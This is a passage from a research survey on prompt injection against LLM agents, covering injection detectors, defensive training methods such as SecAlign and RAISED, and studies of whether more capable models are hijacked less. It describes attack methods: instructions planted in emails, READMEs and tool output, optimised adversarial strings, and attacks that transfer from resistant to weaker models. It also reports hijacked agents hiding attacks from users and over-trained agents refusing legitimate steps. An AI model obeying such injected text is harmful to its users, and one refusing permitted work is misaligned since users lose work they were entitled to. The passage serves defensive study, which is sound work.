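- The 8-billion-parameter model raised few false alarms. It missed 26.59% of the injections without reasoning and 15.78% with it.
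- The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors of either kind in either mode.

Reasoning changed how readily the 0.6-billion-parameter model flagged text, but didn't make it good at telling injections from harmless text. The two larger models were better at this. However, these results cover only four well-known attacks, none tailored to the detector. Shi and colleagues ran their adaptive attack only with GPT-4.1 as the detector, so whether the 32-billion-parameter model is harder to fool than the 8-billion one remains open.

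Among text classifiers, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 had no consistent advantage over the 22M version in Liu's tests, which also used fixed attacks.

### Larger classifiers under attack

The best study of how a classifier's size affects its resistance to attack is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), though it is older and does not concern prompt injection. The researchers built classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam and deciding whether a film review was positive. They used two families of open models, the larger of which, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. A program then added to each text a short string of tokens optimised to make that particular classifier change its answer. The researchers counted only texts the classifier had originally got right, so that ordinary mistakes would not look like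 successful attacks.

Among classifiers without special training, larger ones were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The smallest and largest Pythia models were about equally accurate on ordinary spam (98% and 99%), so accuracy on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how a classifier will do under attack.

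Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but more computing power overall, because each round required more. Any advantage the large models had at the start persisted but did not grow.

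Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training on strings added at the end of a text, the larger classifiers also resisted most strings inserted 90% of the way through, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. None of the classifiers reliably resisted the same kind of string placed at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also asked how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. For a given size of model, the relationship was roughly

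attack compute ∝ (training compute)^*s*, with *s* < 1

If *s* were 0.5, doubling the training would force the attacker to use only about 41% more compute. Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. But larger models took more compute to attack at the outset, and the researchers think defence could eventually need less compute than attack if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from spam filters attacked with meaningless strings. The trend might be different for attackers who rewrite an email in fluent prose or address an LLM detector directly.

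### At the same false-positive rate

A comparison is fair only if both detectors are set to flag the same share of harmless texts. This is hard with an LLM detector that only answers yes or no, because the operator has no threshold to adjust. Rewording the question can make the model flag more or fewer texts, but the operator can't control by how much.

The web-page tests by Chen and colleagues allow a partial answer. They gave general-purpose models the same prompt and the same pages, half of which contained an injection. The share of injections each model missed therefore follows from the published figures:

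missed = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false-positive rate

The table gives the results on HTML pages, with the miss rates calculated in this way.

| Developer | Model | Harmless pages flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 21% | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 nano | 48% | 5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 2% |
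| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46% | 3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 20% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 3% |

In the first three pairs, the stronger model missed fewer injections and raised fewer false alarms than the cheaper model from the same developer. The same holds for the two other text versions of the pages. The stronger model would therefore also miss fewer injections at the cheaper model's false-positive rate. For example, if Sonnet 5 flagged additional pages at random until it raised as many false alarms as Haiku 4.5, it would catch a few more injections by chance.

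The comparison doesn't cover the low false-positive rates operators want. Nobody would deploy a detector that flags half of all harmless pages, and we can't tell from these figures how many injections Sonnet 5 would miss if it flagged only 1% of them. We also can't rank the strongest models, because Opus 5.5 raises far fewer false alarms than Sonnet 5 but misses many more injections. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra flags fewer harmless pages than GPT-5.5 but misses slightly more injections. Some of these differences may come from how each model interprets the prompt.

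The test may also favour the stronger models. GPT-5.5 was one of the three frontier models that voted on the benchmark's injections, so the benchmark could not have included attacks that only a cheaper model would recognise.

All these injections were fixed, too. To show whether capability makes a detector harder to fool, an experiment would have to change only the detector's model, hold the false-positive rate at, say, 1%, and give the same attacker the same number of attempts against each detector. The attack would also have to work on the same assistant each time. No 2026 study of this kind has turned up. *WARD* (2026) comes fairly close, testing several detectors for web agents against the same generated attacks. Existing detectors missed many more injections than before, while the paper's own detector held up well, but the detectors differ in training and design as well as capability.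 *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) asserts, without measuring it, that a detector 10% stronger on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

Training may affect how hard a detector is to fool, even when its size doesn't change. PIGuard was harder to fool than ProtectAI's classifier, which uses the same encoder, when Nasr and colleagues attacked both with their search program. However, the two detectors' false-positive rates weren't matched.

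## How models are trained to ignore injected instructions

Developers already train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. That training teaches a model to judge the content of a request. But an injection like the one in the marketing email may contain no forbidden request, so the model also has to learn whose instructions to follow.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, tested two small open models that had already had ordinary safety training. They injected an instruction to begin the answer with a particular harmless word. Hand-written attacks worked more than half the time on both models, and computer-optimised attacks worked 89% of the time on one and 97% on the other. The researchers conclude that ordinary safety training gives no protection against injection. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model might still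 refuse an injected instruction that asks for something forbidden.

Refusing would also be the wrong response to an injection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent has to ignore the injected passage and still use the rest of the document for the user's task, whereas a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse its user.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by role tag, with the system first, then the user, then tool results. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system and the user.

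Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let *B*_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*_i be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Starting from the top rank,

*B*_i = *B*_(i−1) ∩ *C*_i if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise *B*_i = *B*_(i−1).

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if some response can satisfy it along with everything above it. In the inbox example, the user asked for urgent messages, so the order to leave out the deadline conflicts with the request and the model should ignore it. But the order to mark the message as read doesn't conflict with anything the user said. Taken literally, the rule would allow the model to follow that order, because it excludes orders in tool results only when they conflict with higher-ranked instructions.

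In experiments done in 2022 and described in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) put users' text between tags and fine-tuned three small versions of GPT-3 to ignore instructions inside them. Attempts to hijack the task succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time before this training and never succeeded after it. The test used only a handful of attack texts, and the researchers note that later work found weaknesses in defences of this kind.

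### Marking data apart from instructions

StruQ, also from 2024, reserves special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about attacking such defences, explains that a filter removes these tokens from untrusted text, so that an email can't contain a genuine marker. StruQ's developers then fine-tuned models on examples in which the data contained an injected instruction and the target answer ignored it. If *x* is the whole input and *y*_w is the target answer, the training minimises

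loss = −log *p*(*y*_w | *x*)

where *p*(*y*_w | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that answer.

A model trained with StruQ learns only from examples how to treat the text after the marker, so the marker doesn't enforce the boundary the way parameterised queries do.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues see a second weakness in the loss, which rewards the desired answer without penalising undesired ones. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens there are *V*^L possible answers of length *L*, so making one more likely does little to lower the probability of any other particular answer, including the one the attacker wants. In their tests, StruQ stopped the hand-written attacks, but the optimised ones still succeeded 27% and 45% of the time on the two models.

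### Training on pairs of answers

SecAlign trains the model on a good and a bad answer to the same input, which contains an injected instruction. It can build these pairs from any public collection of instructions and answers, without human labeling. For example, one instruction in the collection asks for a Python function that determines whether a number is prime. SecAlign appends a question from another example, whether dinosaurs exist, to the data. The good answer is the Python function, and the bad answer is that dinosaurs are extinct, which is the correct answer to the other example.

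The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching models which of two answers people prefer. Its loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)) − log(π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)) ] )

Here *x* is the attacked input, *y*_w the Python function and *y*_l the answer about dinosaurs. π gives the probabilities assigned by the model being trained, and π_ref those assigned by a frozen copy from before training. σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sensitive the training is to a change. SecAlign sets β to 0.1.

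At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training leaves the probability of the Python function unchanged and lowers the log-probability of the dinosaur answer by 20, the expression in square brackets becomes 20 and the loss falls to −log σ(2), or about 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the Python function had fallen by 5 and that of the dinosaur answer by 25, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the good answer less likely.

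After SecAlign training, none of the hand-written attacks worked, and the optimised ones succeeded 1% and 8% of the time. A language-model judge rated the trained models' ordinary answers about as highly as before. These results are a large improvement over StruQ, especially since the training used only simple injections. But the main test always placed the same instruction at the end of a short text, and an agent's work is much more varied. MetaSecAlign, a later model with 70 billion parameters, was trained with an improved version of the method, but Nasr and colleagues' search program defeated it almost every time.

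The pair method can also teach models the instruction hierarchy. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. This gap matters because many injections give the model a rival goal.

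The researchers used 9,544 artificial training examples. In one, the system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message contains an instruction to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. The model has to follow the first instruction and treat the second as text. The researchers measured resistance as performance with conflicting instructions divided by performance without them. Across four benchmarks, training on these examples alone raised resistance by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. In one test, a software project's README file contained a request to install something. The original Qwen model tried to run the installer, while the trained one summarised the project and asked whether to run it.

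Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's set raised resistance by 18.0 and 10.5 points over training on that part alone. Some of this gain could come from more data, since the combined set was two and a half times as large. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

### Reinforcement learning against generated attacks

SecAlign's developers write all the attacks before training starts. With reinforcement learning, the attacks can change as the model improves. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

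Each task in *IH-Challenge* consists of a high-ranking rule, a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it, and a gap for a lower-ranking message. A second language model, without safety restrictions, writes this message. It tests a message on the current version of the model being trained and revises the message based on whether the answer broke the rule, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then has to answer the final message.

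The rules are deliberately easy to follow, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so a low score means the model obeyed the wrong source, not that the problem was hard. Because a model could easily keep secrets by refusing everything, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests worded to look forbidden and counted refusals of those as failures.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also reached the top score on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, though that test uses fixed attacks. Its score on hard science questions did not change. Its answers to typical ChatGPT questions beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training.

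### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Developers can also train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, collect every injection that works, and then train the agent on them. He et al. tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks is the best one for this purpose. They compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a set of simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday jobs. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

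The researchers trained two models on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, which here means copying the actions the model took when there was no attack. They then attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training, two of which revise each injection up to about 250 times. The table shows the share of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three. The last column covers a third tool, which He and colleagues built.

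| Model | Training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. However, with only 40 tasks, a single task changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. The difference in the first row, 11 hijacked tasks against 19, is of borderline significance by the usual statistical tests, and in the other three rows the two tools differ by only one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually easy to attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had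 already worked on the unprotected Qwen model. The study gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection makes a better defence, but not to think that it usually makes a worse one.

He and colleagues think the tools kept finding the same few attacks in new wording. Once a tool learns that it works to claim the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating that claim on every task. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

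To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a set of recurring techniques, and another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks the tools had never seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after two of nine rounds, though the tool kept collecting attacks.

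PIPETTE's attack tool earns a bonus for new techniques:

bonus = success × (1 − share of the attack that known techniques explain)

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. The bonus reached its aim, since PIPETTE's score on Qwen3-4B rose to about 0.60 and its attacks produced the best defence in all four setups. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection is no handicap if it is varied. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety fully explains the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer, and they have not compared the rating model's judgements with people's.

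### What resistance costs the user

The same training made the agents worse at ordinary work. Before training on the two published tools' attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of AgentDojo's tasks when there was no attack. Afterwards it completed 26% to 30% with reinforcement learning and 15% to 16% with supervised training. The supervised versions were also hijacked less often, which may be partly because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's order.

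Supervised training shows the model the right actions but gives it no feedback when it does something else. Reinforcement learning does, but only as a single score for the whole task:

reward = *U* × (1 − *A*)

*U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that ignores the injection but stops before finishing the user's task gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker, although the two mistakes need different corrections.

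In *RAISED*, Dhouib and colleagues describe a typical failure of models trained to resist injection. A user tells an agent to change a password and to finish without further help, and the service sends a verification code that the agent can look up. The original model finds the code and changes the password, but the model trained to resist injection stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers found such failures after both supervised training and MetaSecAlign's method. They suggest this happens because both methods constantly train the model not to follow directions in tool results and rarely train it to follow legitimate ones.

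More training can make a model both safer and less useful. When Dhouib and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model, with MetaSecAlign for twice as long, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%. The model's score on one programming test also fell, from 64.6% to 13.4%, though its score on another barely changed. A developer who chose the version with the lowest attack success rate might not notice the lower programming score.

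If training examples include data only when it contains an attack, a model could learn to treat all data as an attack. One remedy is to include harmless data in the training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds harmless tool output or documents to 70% of the examples in which the data is not the source of the conflict.

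If the software discards every document a detector flags, the agent can also fail to finish users' tasks. In one test by He and colleagues, an attack that imitated the formatting of a conversation hijacked Qwen3-4B 46.19% of the time when there was no defence, and the agent completed 31.90% of users' tasks. Meta's PromptGuard cut the attack's success rate to 0.24%, but it also cut task completion to 16.19%. PIPETTE's full training cut the attack's success rate to 1.43% and raised task completion to 58.10%.

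### Learning from the model's own behaviour

To avoid these costs, RAISED trains the model to behave as it would have without the injection. This is called self-distillation because the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model. The teacher first generates small tasks with simulated tools and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The prompts for generating tasks encourage ones in which a tool result contains a legitimate next step, such as using a verification code. The teacher then writes injections for some of the tool results without access to the user's request.

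The student, a copy that the researchers train, then reads the same records with or without the injections. At each token of the solution, it has to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token:

loss = sum over *i* of *D*_KL( *q*_i ‖ *p*(· | *h*′_i) )

Here *q*_i are the teacher's probabilities after reading the clean text, and *p*(· | *h*′_i) are the student's after reading *h*′_i, which may contain an injection. *D*_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are identical. This loss gives the student a fixed target, so it penalises any change in the model's behaviour on clean text, whereas SecAlign's loss only widens the gap between a good and a bad answer.

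Dhouib and colleagues compared the training methods on Gemma-4-12B. The middle three rows of the table use the same public data, so they differ only in method. The last row uses tasks the model generated for its own training.

| Training | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
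| Supervised | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Pairs of answers (DPO) | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Self-distillation | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Every method stopped nearly all of these fixed attacks, and they differed mainly in how much ordinary work the agent could still do. That difference was largest on AgentDyn, where tasks more often require the agent to follow instructions from third parties. Both the loss and the choice of training tasks mattered. When the researchers stopped steering the model towards tasks with legitimate instructions in tool results, RAISED's completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 83.5% to 80.8%, close to the result with public data.

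RAISED copies the original model's mistakes along with its strengths, and nobody has tested it on the largest models. Dhouib and colleagues attacked their trained models with PISmith, but for most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never found a successful attack to learn from. They explicitly do not count this failure as evidence of robustness.

PIPETTE's full training combines several of these ideas. It teaches the agent to check before each action whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores each token by comparing how likely the model is to write it when told to ignore the injection with how likely it is when told to obey. He and colleagues tested the training with a search program that revised each injection up to 248 times. After training, the program's success rate on 40 tasks fell from 70% to 5% against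 Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% against gpt-oss-20b. The trained models completed about as many ordinary tasks as the originals. But the attacker ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often. They also collected their training attacks only from the original model, so those attacks would not cover any weakness that the training introduced.

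### One stream of tokens

None of this training gives the model a separate channel for instructions. Even StruQ's markers are tokens in the same sequence as the email. Training changes how likely the model is to act on a passage, but the loss measures this only on the training examples, so training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an injected instruction that is worded differently.

Dhouib and colleagues measured how much injections still influenced Gemma internally after training. They gave the model 88 pairs of texts, identical except for an injection, and compared its internal activity on each pair. At the layer where the injection had the strongest effect, RAISED cut the relative change by about half, from 0.45 to 0.23, but did not eliminate it. In a related check on 72 of the pairs, the share in which the model began the attacker's tool call fell from 62.5% to 12.5%.

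The source of a passage would not be enough to separate safe instructions from injected ones either. The verification code and the instruction hidden in the marketing email both reach the agent as tool results, with the same tag and rank. A model that ignored every instruction in tool results would be safe from the marketing email but could not finish changing the password. To tell the two apart, the model has to determine which instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write the email to influence that decision.

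## Whether more capable models are hijacked less

A more capable model should be better at telling which instructions serve its user, especially if it can keep track of the user's request through a long task. But it may also follow an injection that a weaker model would miss, such as one buried in a long document or written in another language, and it is more likely to carry out the attacker's instruction correctly.

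For an injection to succeed, the agent has to read the instruction, adopt it and complete it, so

attack success rate = P(reads) × P(adopts, having read) × P(completes, having adopted)

More capable models tend to read more injections and complete more of the ones they adopt, but they may adopt fewer of those they read. Suppose a weak assistant reads 90% of injections, adopts half of those, and completes 20% of the ones it adopts. Attacks on it succeed 9% of the time. If a stronger assistant reads every injection, adopts 20%, and completes 90% of those, attacks on it succeed 18% of the time, even though it adopts fewer than half as many.

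Early evidence suggested that larger models were easier to hijack. In the 2022 experiments that Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen later published, attacks succeeded 7.85% of the time on GPT-2 and 24.28% on the much larger GPT-3. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched the same year for tasks on which larger models do worse, gave an award to a prompt-injection task. Larger models were more likely to obey the injected instruction over part of the range of sizes tested. GPT-2 was bad at following instructions in general, so much of its apparent resistance may have been an inability to follow the injected ones. These results show that capability can make a model easier to hijack, but developers had not yet begun to train models to rank instructions by source, so the results are weak evidence about models with that training.

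### A competition with 13 models

The largest recent comparison is the public competition that supplied the inbox example. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so a model's reputation should not have affected how often people chose it. They also had vendors switch off any detectors that normally run in front of the models, so the rates measure only the models' own resistance.

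The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. However, most models faced a similar number of people, and successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the ranking.

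Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to hijack. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. When the models did take the harmful action, the more capable ones were also less likely to meet the other conditions, such as concealing the attack from the user. Haiku met them in 41.9% of these cases, Sonnet in 37.1% and Opus in 23.7%. Attacks also succeeded less often on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite than on the less capable Nova 1 Premier.

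The pattern was much weaker across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of that gap exists because Kimi cannot process images, so it was not tested on scenarios that involve operating a screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, against 8.9% when it called tools. Dziemian and colleagues calculate that Gemini would still have ranked last without those scenarios, but by a smaller margin.

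MetaSecAlign, an older open model trained to resist injections, was less resistant than the best commercial models. The organisers kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario for later tests. They kept 44 against Opus 4.5 and 217 against MetaSecAlign, so people must have broken MetaSecAlign in at least 25 scenarios.

### What 13 models can show

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of *r* = −0.31 (*p* = 0.3) between models' attack success rates and their GPQA Diamond scores. More capable models tended to be hijacked less, but a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 30% of the time if there were no relationship.

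It would be a mistake to conclude from this that capability doesn't matter. The standard way to put a range around a correlation first converts it to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) = −0.32

With 13 models, the standard error of *z* is 1/√(13 − 3), or 0.32. The 95% interval for *z* is therefore −0.94 to 0.30, which converts to about −0.74 to 0.29 for *r*. Differences in GPQA score would account for more than half of the variation in attack success if *r* were −0.74, while more capable models would be hijacked slightly more often if it were 0.29. The competition results therefore can't show whether capability has a sizeable benefit. With a correlation of −0.31, it would take about 41 models for the interval to exclude zero.

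The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the calculation treats the 13 models as independent cases. Three are from one Claude generation, two are GPT-5 models and two are Amazon's, and models from the same developer share much of their training. Most of the 13 also competed with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) switched off, but their published GPQA scores may come from runs with it on.

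Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. Models with similar GPQA scores varied widely in their resistance to hijacking, which supports this conclusion, though the researchers had no direct measure of training. They note similar evidence from an earlier contest, the 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition, where attacks only had to make a tool-using agent misbehave and did not have to stay hidden from the user. Google's researchers reached a similar view in their 2025 paper on defending Gemini, warning that a more capable model is not necessarily more secure. On the b3 benchmark (2026), which tests the language models inside agents with attacks collected from the public, reasoning improved security, but model size made no clear difference.

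### Attacks transfer downwards

The competition also showed that attacks that work on resistant models tend to work on weaker ones, while the reverse is rare. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 saved attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest targets, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

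Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same asymmetry in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They ran agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon, and planted text meant to persuade the agent to click a link or button leading to the attacker's site. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant of the six models, an average of 82.5% also worked on each other model. For DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant, the average was 39.1%.

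One explanation is that an attack must be strong to beat a resistant model, whereas success against a weak model is poor evidence of strength because almost any attack works on it. The competition results may exaggerate the effect, because people who found a working attack on one model could adapt it for others. Korgul and colleagues used the same 630 fixed attacks on every model, so such adaptation can't explain their result.

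The models also share some weaknesses. In the competition, one attack template worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a flaw in how developers teach models to follow instructions, since the template succeeded on several companies' models.

Because of this asymmetry, a test that reuses old attacks found mostly against weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is. Only about 67 of the 2,679 replayed attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5, and roughly a third or more of those came from the 44 that people had originally found against it. An attacker can practise on the most resistant model available, then use whatever works on other models.

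### When weakness looks like resistance

In the tests by Korgul and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model from Meta, had the second-lowest attack success rate. It was also by far the worst at the users' tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
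| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

An agent that completes 22% of its tasks may fail before it reaches the planted text, or fail to click the intended button. Its 17% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that it resists prompt injection.

Across all six models, the correlation between task completion and attack success is −0.02, so there seems to be no relationship. Without Llama 4 Maverick it is −0.73, which would suggest that capability helps a lot. Five models are too few to establish that, but the comparison shows how a single weak agent can hide a trend. A fairer measure would count only runs in which the agent read the injection and had shown that it could perform the attacker's action. Korgul and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring only one click, which removes most of the difficulty of completing an attack but not of reaching it.

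### Coding agents with a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks. Each agent received one of 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a service, and could run one command per turn in an isolated computer environment. The researchers planted one of 56 harmful instructions where the agent was likely to read it, such as in a README file, a configuration file or a program's output. GPT-4o-mini then read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had changed what the agent did.

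Without a defence, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, close to the competition's −0.31 with GPQA Diamond. It was plotted for only 16 of the 19 models, so its 95% interval is wide, at about −0.68 to 0.25. The omitted models include GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which tied with one other model for the highest task-completion rate. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded unusually often for such a capable model.

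The table compares a larger and a smaller model from each family, which removes some of the differences between developers. Both models were tested in the same harness, though not always on exactly the same set of attacks.

| Family | Smaller model: tasks completed | Smaller model: attacks succeeded | Larger model: tasks completed | Larger model: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B and 8B) | 17.5% | 29.9% | 45.0% | 22.0% |
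| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 62.5% | 18.7% | 72.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B and 32B) | 72.5% | 20.9% | 67.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash-Lite and Flash) | 67.5% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 (Nano and standard) | 65.0% | 8.4% | 92.5% | 26.3% |

The larger model was hijacked more often in three of the five families. In two of those, Qwen and Gemini, it also completed slightly fewer tasks without an attack, so it was not more capable at this work. Each model had only 40 such tasks, so differences of 5 to 7.5 points in completion amount to only two or three tasks. GPT-5 is the only clear case of the more capable model being easier to hijack.

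Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. It then carried out both, completing the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. This is what we would expect if greater capability made a model better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. But GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks as GPT-5 when there was no attack, and it was hijacked 12.6% of the time, so a model can be as skilled as GPT-5 at this work without being as easy to hijack.

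Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but the researchers attribute this to a spending limit that cut its runs short, and warn against reading it as robustness. Their automatic check for concrete evidence, such as a changed file, recorded 11.4% for the same model and 19.6% for GPT-5.4, which shrinks GPT-5.4's advantage over GPT-5 (25.8%). This check can count a coincidence as an attack, but the judging model misses real attacks. In a sample of 219 runs that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 they considered hijacked, although the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases.

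Nguyen and colleagues also found that models which took more steps on ordinary tasks were hijacked more often (*r* ≈ 0.50). But the relationship disappeared when they compared long and short runs by the same model. The correlation is therefore presumably due to some other difference between models, rather than to longer runs giving the agent more chances to read the injection, and capping the number of steps might do nothing for security. The link with MMLU-Pro could be misleading for the same reason. That is harder to check, because each model has only one MMLU-Pro score, so nobody can compare more and less capable runs by the same model.

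### The operator's choices

The software around a model can change the results as much as the choice of model does. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding harnesses, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too, so the change of harness may not explain the whole drop.

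Incompetence may again be part of the reason for the drop. GPT-4o-mini completed 62.6% of users' tasks under attack in the original harness, but only 20.5% of the repeated ones in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. It had also been hijacked about five times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the original harness, yet in Claude Code 18.9% of the repeated attacks on it still worked, compared with 28% of those on Haiku. Only 25 attacks on Haiku were repeated, so the two rates may not really differ, but a model's rank in one harness needn't carry over to another.

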